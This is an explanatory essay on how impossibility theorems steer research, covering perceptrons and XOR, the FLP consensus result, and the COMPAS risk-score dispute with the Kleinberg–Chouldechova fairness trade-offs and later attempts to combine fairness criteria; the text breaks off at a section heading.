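# How impossibility theorems have steered, and sometimes misled, research on fairness and alignment

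## What does an impossibility theorem prove, and how can it steer research?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can meet every condition on a stated list. Logic, economics, physics and computer science all have famous examples, and two come up often in work on artificial intelligence. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem on voting shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of requirements that each look reasonable. A 2016 theorem on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equitably, shows that a score that predicts risk cannot satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases.

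Researchers also apply such theorems to alignment, which means making an AI system act as its designers, its users or people in general intend. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better one, developers fit a reward function (a numerical score) to those choices, and then they train the model to produce answers that score highly. These people disagree, so the score has to combine their preferences, which is why a theorem about voting is relevant.

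### The common form

Most of these results share one form: no method satisfies conditions A, B and C on every case in domain D, where the domain is the class of cases over which the method has to succeed. A small example fits in a few lines. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. Can anyone choose the weights and the threshold so that the unit fires when exactly one input is on? Computer scientists call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Each of the four possible inputs imposes a requirement:

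- (0, 0) must not fire, so 0 ≤ θ
- (1, 0) must fire, so w₁ > θ
- (0, 1) must fire, so w₂ > θ
- (1, 1) must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no weights can satisfy all the lines.

"No method succeeds on every case" means only that each method fails on at least one case. Different methods may fail on different cases, and a given method may fail rarely. For example, with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, the unit errs on only one of the four inputs, (1, 1).

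Someone who wanted to compute XOR could respond in four ways. The first is to drop a condition, in this case the limit to a single unit. With an added hidden unit that fires only when both inputs are on and sends a signal of −2 to the output unit, the pair computes XOR. The second is to narrow the domain. If the inputs are never both on, the original unit already makes no errors. The third is to allow a tolerance, meaning a stated amount by which a method may miss a condition and still count as meeting it. Three right answers in four may be enough. The fourth is to ask a different question, such as which functions a single unit can compute.

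The proof doesn't determine which of these to choose. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, makes this point about physics, where much of the harm comes from conditions people forget to list. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate types of particle. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that only a trivial combination was possible, and work on the question largely stopped. Within seven years three groups with other aims, whose first papers did not cite the theorem, had found a non-trivial combination, now called supersymmetry. They had used a more general kind of algebra than the one Coleman and Mandula assumed. Dardashti concludes that such theorems are excellent for developing theories but, at first, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes". *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), on a result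 in quantum field theory, names the two attitudes. Researchers who take a "what-not" reading ask which assumption to give up, while those who take a "how-to" reading look for guidance on building the next model.

### What a proof can leave open

A proof that exact success is impossible may not rule out approximate success. For example, a single linear threshold unit cannot compute XOR correctly on all four inputs, but it can on three. Some impossibility results still hold when approximate success is allowed, but showing this requires a further proof that specifies the allowed error.

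A worst-case result also doesn't show how common the bad cases are, because a single one is enough to defeat "every case in D". If (1, 1) turns up once in a thousand inputs, the XOR unit errs once in a thousand. AI researchers faced worst-case results on a larger scale when they found that many of their key problems, in planning, learning and game playing, were NP-complete, which implies that a fast algorithm for every instance of one such problem would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of others. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that this finding dashed hopes of a breakthrough, and that progress came slowly, with methods that worked in some cases and failed in others.

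NP-completeness is also conditional. It rules out a fast general algorithm only if P ≠ NP, roughly the assumption that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. A conditional theorem's conclusion is only as certain as its assumption, whereas the XOR argument relies only on arithmetic.

A theorem that rules out a guarantee of safety doesn't rule out safety itself. Even if no procedure can certify every program as safe, one may still certify many programs, and most programs may be safe anyway. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than forty results, a few of them conjectures, and sorts them into five categories by the kind of obstacle involved. It concludes that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety but leave probabilistic guarantees attainable.

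| Category | What blocks the method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules cannot settle every question about an infinite or self-referring subject | Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Indistinguishability | Different hidden causes produce identical data | Inferring preferences from behaviour alone |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many rival explanations | The no-free-lunch theorems on learning |
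| Trade-offs | No option is best on every criterion | Arrow's theorem, the fairness theorem |
| Intractability | The answer exists but costs too much time or memory | Replacing some deep neural networks with shallow ones |

The categories matter because their remedies differ. More data can help a learner facing a problem of induction. Under indistinguishability, the rival explanations will always predict the same observations, so only an added assumption can separate them.

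Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some theorems are too specific to be very useful, or have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. One of their examples is Yampolskiy's own proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman intelligence will do. The proof depends on an unstated definition of such an intelligence, and it doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough to act on.

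### Telling good steering from bad

An impossibility theorem steers research well when it leads people to shift their effort to a problem that turns out to be solvable. Even a correct theorem misleads them if it causes them to avoid feasible work or to believe a broader claim than anyone has proved.

Comparing a theorem's statement with how textbook writers, reviewers and funders described it can show whether they claimed more than it proved. Showing that the theorem redirected research is harder. Useful evidence includes dates, citations, the reasons researchers gave in papers and interviews, and records of grants and membership. A change of direction that came before the proof cannot be its effect, unless the argument was already circulating informally. Later success on an abandoned problem shows that the problem had a solution, though perhaps not one within reach of the people who gave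 it up. Nobody can observe the same field without the theorem, so every judgment about its effect on research is an inference, and some are much better supported than others.

### Agreement between computers

Distributed computing offers a fairly clean example of an impossibility theorem steering research well. Several computers often have to agree on a single value, for instance whether to keep a database transaction or discard it. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that in a fully asynchronous network no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one computer may stop without warning. In such a network, the computers have no shared clock and messages may take arbitrarily long, so a computer waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other computer has stopped or is only slow. The result holds even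 if every message to a working computer eventually arrives and no computer sends false information.

The proof follows undecided states of the whole system, meaning states from which both outcomes, 0 and 1, are still reachable. At least one starting state is undecided. If none were, there would be two starting states that differ only in one computer's input but lead to opposite decisions. If that computer stopped at the outset, the others would have identical information in both cases and would have to decide the same way, which is a contradiction. The longer part of the proof shows that from any undecided state, whichever message is due next, some order of events delivers it and leaves the system undecided. Repeating this step forever delivers every message without the system ever reaching a decision.

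Fischer and colleagues thus proved that finishing cannot be guaranteed. A run goes on forever only if events keep happening in exactly the wrong order. The researchers conclude that their result does not show such problems cannot be "solved" in practice, and they suggest making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring a protocol to finish only with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none stops later.

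Researchers pursued both options. Randomised protocols let the computers toss coins, so that the probability of never reaching a decision is zero; Michael Ben-Or presented one in August 1983. Partly synchronous protocols assume a network that eventually delivers messages within some time limit. The dates are consistent with the theorem having prompted this work, since Fischer and colleagues released it as a technical report in September 1982, and the 1985 paper describes the progress on both options as coming after that first announcement. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (The Paper Trail, 2008) adds that the theorem settled a dispute that had run for five to ten years. Fischer and colleagues identified both ways around the theorem, and others published solutions using them within a couple of years. That is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, though someone might have tried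 coin tosses anyway.

Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, explained why engineers carry on after an impossibility proof. They have "some flexibility in their goals" and may settle for a method that works with high enough probability. The theorem may lead them to clarify what they claim their system does.

### The dispute over perceptrons

The other case is much murkier. Perceptrons were early neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed from the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In the simplest version, a layer of fixed units each look at part of a grid of points, and adjustable weights connect them to an output unit like the one in the XOR example. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed this machine in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They asked how many points any one fixed unit would have to look at. To tell whether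 the number of lit points is odd or even, at least one unit must look at the entire grid. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the number grows without limit as the grid grows. (XOR is the odd-or-even problem with two points.)

These theorems are about networks with one layer of adjustable weights. For networks with more layers, the book offers only a short conjecture, which *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) carefully separates from the proofs. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

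The usual story is that *Perceptrons* killed the field, and an Open University course page repeats that the book is often credited with ending the generous funding of perceptrons. It seems beyond doubt that many people believed a wider claim than the book proved. Papert, who co-wrote it, agreed. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he blamed AI researchers' taste for universal verdicts, which made it "almost inevitable" that they would treat the work as proof that neural nets were bad in general, even though more than half of the book is about things perceptrons can do. Papert also admitted that the research was driven partly by hostility and by a worry that neural networks were wasting money and effort.

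The dates cast doubt on the usual account, in which the theorems stopped feasible work. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, reports that Bernard Widrow's group had moved from neural networks to signal processing by the mid-1960s, and that the Stanford Research Institute group left the field when its funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to win larger sums well before the book came out. Neural network researchers already knew that a hidden unit solves the XOR problem, but they had no good way of training networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow called the proofs "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been building.

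Minsky and Papert's arguments may have discouraged neural network research before their book was published, because many of them were well known by the mid-1960s. Olazaran treats the book as the last push in a longer struggle. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran attributes the official reading of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and to its control over money and authority. The Open University page connects the fall of the perceptron with a funding collapse across AI, but Haigh found that membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. That growth is consistent with Olazaran's account, but the figures cover AI as a whole and cannot show how many people would otherwise have worked on neural networks.

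The guess about more layers was wrong. By the mid-1980s researchers had a practical method for training multilayer networks, and Papert describes a small one that learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. Denicoff thought it too easy to conclude that Rosenblatt would have found such a method in 1970 with more funding, because he had heard so many researchers say they had needed only one more year and one more million dollars.

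## Why can a risk score not meet every common definition of fairness?

The best-known theorem about algorithmic fairness came out of a public argument over software in American courts. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. It uses answers to 137 questions, some from defendants and the rest from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, but ProPublica's May 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

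A high risk score can lead to a longer sentence. ProPublica describes a Wisconsin judge who saw a man's COMPAS scores, rejected a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later reduced the sentence to 18 months, after the designer of COMPAS testified that he had not built it for sentencing.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters then searched public records for new arrests within two years. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The counts came out like this:

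| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Four statistics from this table matter for everything that follows. To "flag" someone here means to give them a medium or high score.

- The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case a new arrest. It is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).
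- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. It is 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488).
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag. It is 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966).
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

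ProPublica's case rested on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low one. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias, and the company pointed to the PPV, which was roughly the same for both groups. About six in ten flagged people in each group went on to have a new arrest.

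Manish Raghavan, who helped to prove the theorem that came out of the dispute, points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024) that both sides were right about the data but disagreed about the right way to measure racial bias.

There were also disputes about method, but none of them removes the gap between Black and white defendants. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low by counting medium scores as flags. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, because among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged.

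Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a real mistake. ProPublica had dropped people whose scores were less than two years old if they had no new arrest, but had kept them if they did, which added 998 reoffenders to the sample. Without those people the base rates fall to 43% and 30%, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change at all, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates hardly move, because the extra people had scores much like those of the other reoffenders. (Northpointe had used the same files and missed the mistake as well.)

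A new arrest is not the same as a new crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap in base rates partly reflects policing. The theorem applies to the recorded outcomes regardless of how they arose.

### Three conditions and two exceptions

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, hoped at first that COMPAS could be adjusted to satisfy both sides. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica (*Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, December 2016). By then four groups of researchers, working separately, had concluded that no adjustment could satisfy both.

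The most general of these results is in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They treat a score as a probability between 0 and 1 and ask for three things:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among people with a score of z, a share z have the outcome, in every group.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
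- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Without calibration, a score of 0.3 might mean a 40% risk for one group and a 20% risk for the other, and a judge would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. The balance conditions express ProPublica's complaint in terms of scores. For example, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

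Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect, meaning that the available information settles who will have the outcome, or if the groups have equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everybody the shared base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but it is useless for telling people apart. Even then, a badly built score can still fail the conditions.

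The proof uses only school algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of its members with the outcome. The balance conditions require x to have the same value in both groups, and likewise y.

Calibration fixes the average score of the whole group. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. This holds at every score, so the scores in the group add up to the number of members who have the outcome, and the average score is p. But that average is also a mixture of x and y, in the proportions 1 − p and p. So in each group

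(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y).

The quantity in brackets is the same for both groups. If their base rates differ, multiplying it by two different values of p can give the same x only if the quantity is zero. Then x = 0, so y = 1. Because all scores lie between 0 and 1, prediction must be perfect, with everyone without the outcome scoring exactly 0 and everyone with it scoring exactly 1.

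For example, suppose the base rates are 0.51 and 0.39, and people who have the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. The equation then requires people without the outcome to average 0.42 in the first group and 0.26 in the second.

This argument uses calibration only to show that a group's average score equals its base rate. The impossibility therefore still holds for a score that is wrong at particular values but right on average in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version for scores that nearly meet the conditions.

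Neither exception applies in Broward County, where the base rates differ by 12 points and COMPAS is far from perfect. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS was 65% accurate in a study by Dressel and Farid, while online volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants were 62% accurate.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) restates the result in a way that makes it easier to see why there are exactly two exceptions. For any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups equals the product of two numbers. The first is the score's mean squared error. The second is the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. Among the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's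 data, Black defendants are 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without, so the second number is about 0.12. Meeting all three conditions makes the sum zero, which requires either zero error, meaning perfect prediction, or no difference in shares, meaning equal base rates.

Researchers in educational testing had proved something very similar 45 years earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how Darlington compared two definitions of a fair test in 1971. Cleary's definition required a single line to predict performance from test scores equally well for each group, which is close to calibration. Thorndike's required the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. Darlington rewrote both in terms of correlations. Let a be the correlation between group and performance, and r the correlation between test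 score and performance. Cleary's definition then requires the correlation between group and test score to be a/r, and Thorndike's requires it to be a. These agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly (r = 1) or the groups do not differ in average performance (a = 0). (Hutchinson and Mitchell think Cleary's formula also needs normally distributed data.) Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976.

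### Error rates at a cut-off

Courts often act on a label such as "high risk" and not on a probability. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a version of the conflict for labels, starting from the same Broward County figures. It comes from counting flags. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

- pN people have the outcome, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes (1 − FNR)pN correct flags.
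- (1 − p)N people do not have it, and the tool flags a share FPR of them. That makes FPR(1 − p)N mistaken flags.
- A share PPV of all flags are correct, so the number of mistaken flags divided by the number of correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing the second count by the first, setting the result equal to (1 − PPV)/PPV and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

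Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.38 in both groups, roughly midway between the COMPAS figures for Black and white defendants. The last two factors multiply to 0.413 in each group. The first factor is 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61, or 0.64, for white defendants. The FPR must therefore be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A tool with equal PPVs and FNRs could have equal FPRs here only if it never flagged anyone by mistake, since a PPV of 1 makes the FPR zero whatever the base rate.

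A designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. If the PPV stays at 0.60 and the FPR is 30% in both groups, the same formula gives an FNR of 57% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Chouldechova also tried equalising both error rates by changing how COMPAS scores translate into labels. According to ProPublica, the share of flags that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so a flag no longer meant the same thing for the two groups.

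Chouldechova slightly overstates the case in calling the gaps that ProPublica found a direct consequence of equal PPVs and unequal base rates. The formula shows that some gap had to exist, but not that both error rates had to differ by about 20 points. How small the gaps could have been depends on how much the questionnaire reveals about each group.

The formula also undercuts one of ProPublica's replies to Northpointe, which had accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. ProPublica cited the likelihood ratio, (1 − FNR)/FPR, which does not depend on the base rate and was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The formula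 also implies that the likelihood ratios must differ when PPVs are equal and base rates are not, so the reporters had found the same conflict again, not new evidence.

People often confuse Chouldechova's result with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. *Bias in the Machine?*, a 2026 article on AI ethics, credits Chouldechova with showing that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. The first version of Chouldechova's paper assumed that a calibrated score has equal positive predictive values (PPVs) across groups at any cut-off. Chouldechova (2017) corrected this in a revision. PPVs can differ even when a score is calibrated, because the PPV averages over everyone above the cut-off and one group may have more people at the very top.

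Scores that are calibrated within groups can have equal error rates at one cut-off, but not at every cut-off. In a small example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second have the outcome. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of the people with the outcome and 20% of those without it, so 40 of 50 flags are correct in the first group and 24 of 38 in the second. Flagged people receive scores of 0.80 in the first group and 0.63 in the second, and everyone else receives 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. These scores are calibrated within groups because, up to rounding, each matches the share of people with that score who have the outcome. A cut-off at 0.5 also gives the groups equal error rates. However, their PPVs differ, as do their average scores among people with the same outcome.

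### Other definitions, other outcomes

A fourth common definition, statistical parity, requires each group to have the same average score, or the same share of people flagged, regardless of outcomes. When base rates differ, this conflicts with calibration, which makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. It also conflicts with the two balance conditions, unless people with and without the outcome have the same average score.

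Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) go further in *The Pokémon Theorem* and argue that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. They show that if the two groups' data differ in any way, even with equal base rates, a model that meets every criterion on the list will fail some other criterion. The proof is sound, but it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. The criterion that fails is a mathematical function built to detect that difference, and it need not correspond to anything a defendant could complain about. The conflict over COMPAS is more troubling because people had independent reasons for wanting each condition.

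The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also covers only yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes such as income or the length of a hospital stay, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect predictor is both calibrated within groups and balanced across them, even though the groups' averages differ. They give conditions under which the two properties conflict again.

### Human judges and the choice of criterion

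Both proofs also apply to human predictions. If a judge never sees a COMPAS score and detains the defendants who seem likely to reoffend, the judge's predictions sort people into the same four boxes as ProPublica's table, so Chouldechova's formula applies to them. If the judge states probabilities instead, the x-and-y argument applies. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their result holds for human decision-makers, and Raghavan attributes the problem to predicting risk at all, whoever does it. A court may have good reasons to drop its algorithm and return to intuition, but the impossibility results would still apply.

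The choice of which condition to give up also doesn't follow from the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues write that they are not recommending how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. ProPublica's December 2016 headline, which called bias in risk scores "mathematically inevitable", was therefore misleading. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score must fail at least one of the criteria, but unequal error rates can be avoided by accepting unequal PPVs, as Chouldechova's relabelling of the COMPAS scores had shown. People still dispute whether that trade is worth making. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

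## Where did the fairness theorem send research?

Once researchers knew that no adjustment to COMPAS could satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, many of them turned from asking whether the tool was biased to asking which of the conflicting criteria matters and why. Others looked for combinations of criteria that the theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem's influence on this work is unusually well documented. Two of the main technical papers, both from autumn 2017, discuss the theorem as a conflict that their methods have to address, and Kleinberg and Raghavan co-wrote one of them.

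Raghavan's 2024 review, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, reports that no consensus has emerged on fairness criteria, and that a measure that matters in one setting may not matter in another.

### Is a gap in error rates unfair?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends a simple rule: estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, choose an acceptable level of risk, and treat everyone above that level the same way, whatever their group. This rule usually produces unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs between two groups.

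That can happen even if the base rates are equal. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In the first, half the people have a 60% chance of reoffending and half have a 40% chance. In the second, the chances are 90% and 10%. The base rate is 50% in both. A tool that knows everyone's chance exactly, and flags everyone above 50%, will on average flag 20 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, but only 5 of the 50 in the second. The false positive rates are 40% and 10%, even though the tool applied the same rule to everyone and made the best possible predictions. According to Raghavan, the philosopher Brian Hedden uses the possibility of such cases to argue that error rates don't bear on fairness and that calibration is the only one of these measures that does.

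The statistical name for this problem is infra-marginality. A decision rule makes a difference to people near the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people nowhere near it. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) shows that police could lower a tool's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people, as long as the tool scored them as low risk. If police in Broward County had arrested another 1,795 Black people who were not going to reoffend, and COMPAS had given all of them low scores, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 22%, just below the rate for white defendants, even though nobody would have been better off.

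Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal error rates between groups need not be unfair, using the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and 80% of the Bs the teacher gives in each section are correct. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, and 2 of the 10 Bs given there are mistakes. Section 2 has 10 papers that deserve an A, and 4 of the 20 Bs given there are mistakes. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, whose paper in Section 2 deserved an A but got a B, complains that the grading was unfair to his section. Long thinks he can complain about the mistake, but not about unfairness to Section 2, because the teacher applied the same rubric to both sections and it was equally reliable in each.

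Long thinks miscalibration is different. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or higher. The judge is in effect using a lower threshold for Black defendants, and so treating their wrongful detention as less serious. Long doesn't conclude that COMPAS is fair. A calibrated tool may still be needlessly inaccurate, and if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, that could justify a higher threshold for them.

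A decision-maker can also easily discriminate while using calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If people of different races within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas, which resembles the illegal practice of redlining.

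The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues, in Raghavan's summary, that calibration is about whether beliefs are accurate, while fairness is about how people act. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may reveal how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's table the ratio is 1.5 for Black defendants (805 to 532) and 0.8 for white defendants (349 to 461). On its face, the tool seems to have tolerated twice as many needless flags for each missed reoffender when the defendant was Black.

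Infra-marginality affects this ratio as well. Suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 40% chance of reoffending, and a judge detains everyone above 50%. A group with 75 people at the higher level and 25 at the lower will have about 30 false positives and 10 false negatives. With the proportions reversed, the numbers are 10 and 30. The ratios differ by a factor of nine, although the judge weighs mistakes the same way in both groups. This does not refute Hellman, who claims that an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that Hellman's view is therefore compatible with Hedden's and Long's, which they read as denying only that fairness always requires equal error rates. Hedden and Long in fact go further. Loi and Heitz conclude that miscalibration is unfair in some settings and harmless in others,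 depending on whether it leaves one group worse off.

There are also practical arguments for equalising error rates. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist, says that the group with more errors is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Srebro, Moritz Hardt and Eric Price argued that requiring a decision-maker to equalise error rates gives it a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly. Raghavan notes that if the recorded outcomes are biased, equalising error rates can, under some assumptions, make decisions more accurate.

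Examples like the one with equal base rates seem to show decisively that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. But everyone's true risk is known in those examples, whereas in Broward County the only evidence of it was a questionnaire, criminal records and later arrests. A gap in error rates may still be informative there.

### What can be combined, and at what price?

In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues asked how much of ProPublica's demand a developer could meet while keeping scores calibrated. They measured errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues had. The false positive measure is the average score of people without the outcome, and the false negative measure is 1 minus the average score of people with the outcome.

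With the first measure plotted horizontally and the second vertically, calibration confines each group to a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p, where p is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. The impossibility theorem follows, because both measures can be equal across these groups only at that point. But choosing a suitable point on each line can equalise just one of the measures, or one weighted sum of them.

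If the developer already has the best available scores, however, the only way to close the gap is to make predictions worse for the group with the smaller error. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing randomly chosen scores in that group with the group's base rate. Suppose people without the outcome have an average score of 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in the other, and the second group's base rate is 0.40. Replacing a random half of the second group's scores with 0.40 raises the average for its members without the outcome to 0.30 and keeps the scores calibrated. Nobody in the first group benefits. Pleiss and colleagues call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", but they also prove that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors.

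Even this fails for COMPAS. A calibrated score that carries no information gives every white defendant the base rate, 0.39, and no calibrated score can give white defendants without a new arrest a higher average. If we turn ProPublica's table into calibrated scores by giving each defendant the rearrest rate of their group's flagged or unflagged members, Black defendants without a new arrest average about 0.48. Withholding information cannot close that gap. In a test on heart disease data, by contrast, Pleiss and colleagues could equalise a weighted sum of the errors between middle-aged and older patients with little loss of accuracy.

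Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, got further by requiring the score to be calibrated but requiring equal error rates only for the yes-or-no label produced by applying a cut-off to it. The earlier example of calibrated scores with equal error rates at a cut-off of 0.5 meets both requirements.

Their general condition is easy to check. With a cut-off of 0.5, at least half of the flagged people in each group must have the outcome, and fewer than half of the unflagged people must have it. The condition is necessary because scores of at least 0.5 have an average of at least 0.5, and calibration makes that average equal to the share of people with the outcome. It is sufficient because everyone flagged in a group can be given the same score, equal to the share of them who have the outcome, and the same can be done for the unflagged. The labels must also have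 equal error rates, and labels that meet both requirements are easier to find when the data are more informative.

Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the COMPAS scores to remove the gaps in error rates at a cut-off of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. This doesn't contradict Pleiss and colleagues, who equalised average scores rather than error rates at a cut-off. The method partly randomises the scores, and the positive predictive values have to differ between groups. It also guarantees equal error rates only if the judge uses the intended cut-off, or one within a range fixed in advance, which judges aren't obliged to do.

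The result also shows that a calibrated score with a single cut-off does not always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. Long writes that it necessarily does, so that equal rates would require different cut-offs, which is a common overstatement of the theorem. Long could fairly reply that the new method blurs the most accurate scores, so two people with the same estimated risk may still be treated differently because they belong to different groups.

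Reich and Vijaykumar also tried their method on lending, using an American household survey to predict who would keep up with rent and bills. They compared three scores:

| | Reliable payers approved, more educated | Reliable payers approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated score with equal approval of reliable payers | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
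| Score built without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equal treatment of reliable payers cost the lender about 3%. The common practice of leaving out sensitive data was worse for the lender and for both groups of reliable payers.

Another option is to let the tool decline some cases. Raghavan describes classifiers that answer yes, no or "ask a human". If the tool decides only a set of cases in which both groups have the same base rate, it falls under one of the theorem's two exceptions and can in principle meet every condition on those cases. The theorem still applies to the whole process, including the cases the human decides, so deferral may mostly move the conflict to the human, whose error rates nobody publishes.

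### Making calibration stricter

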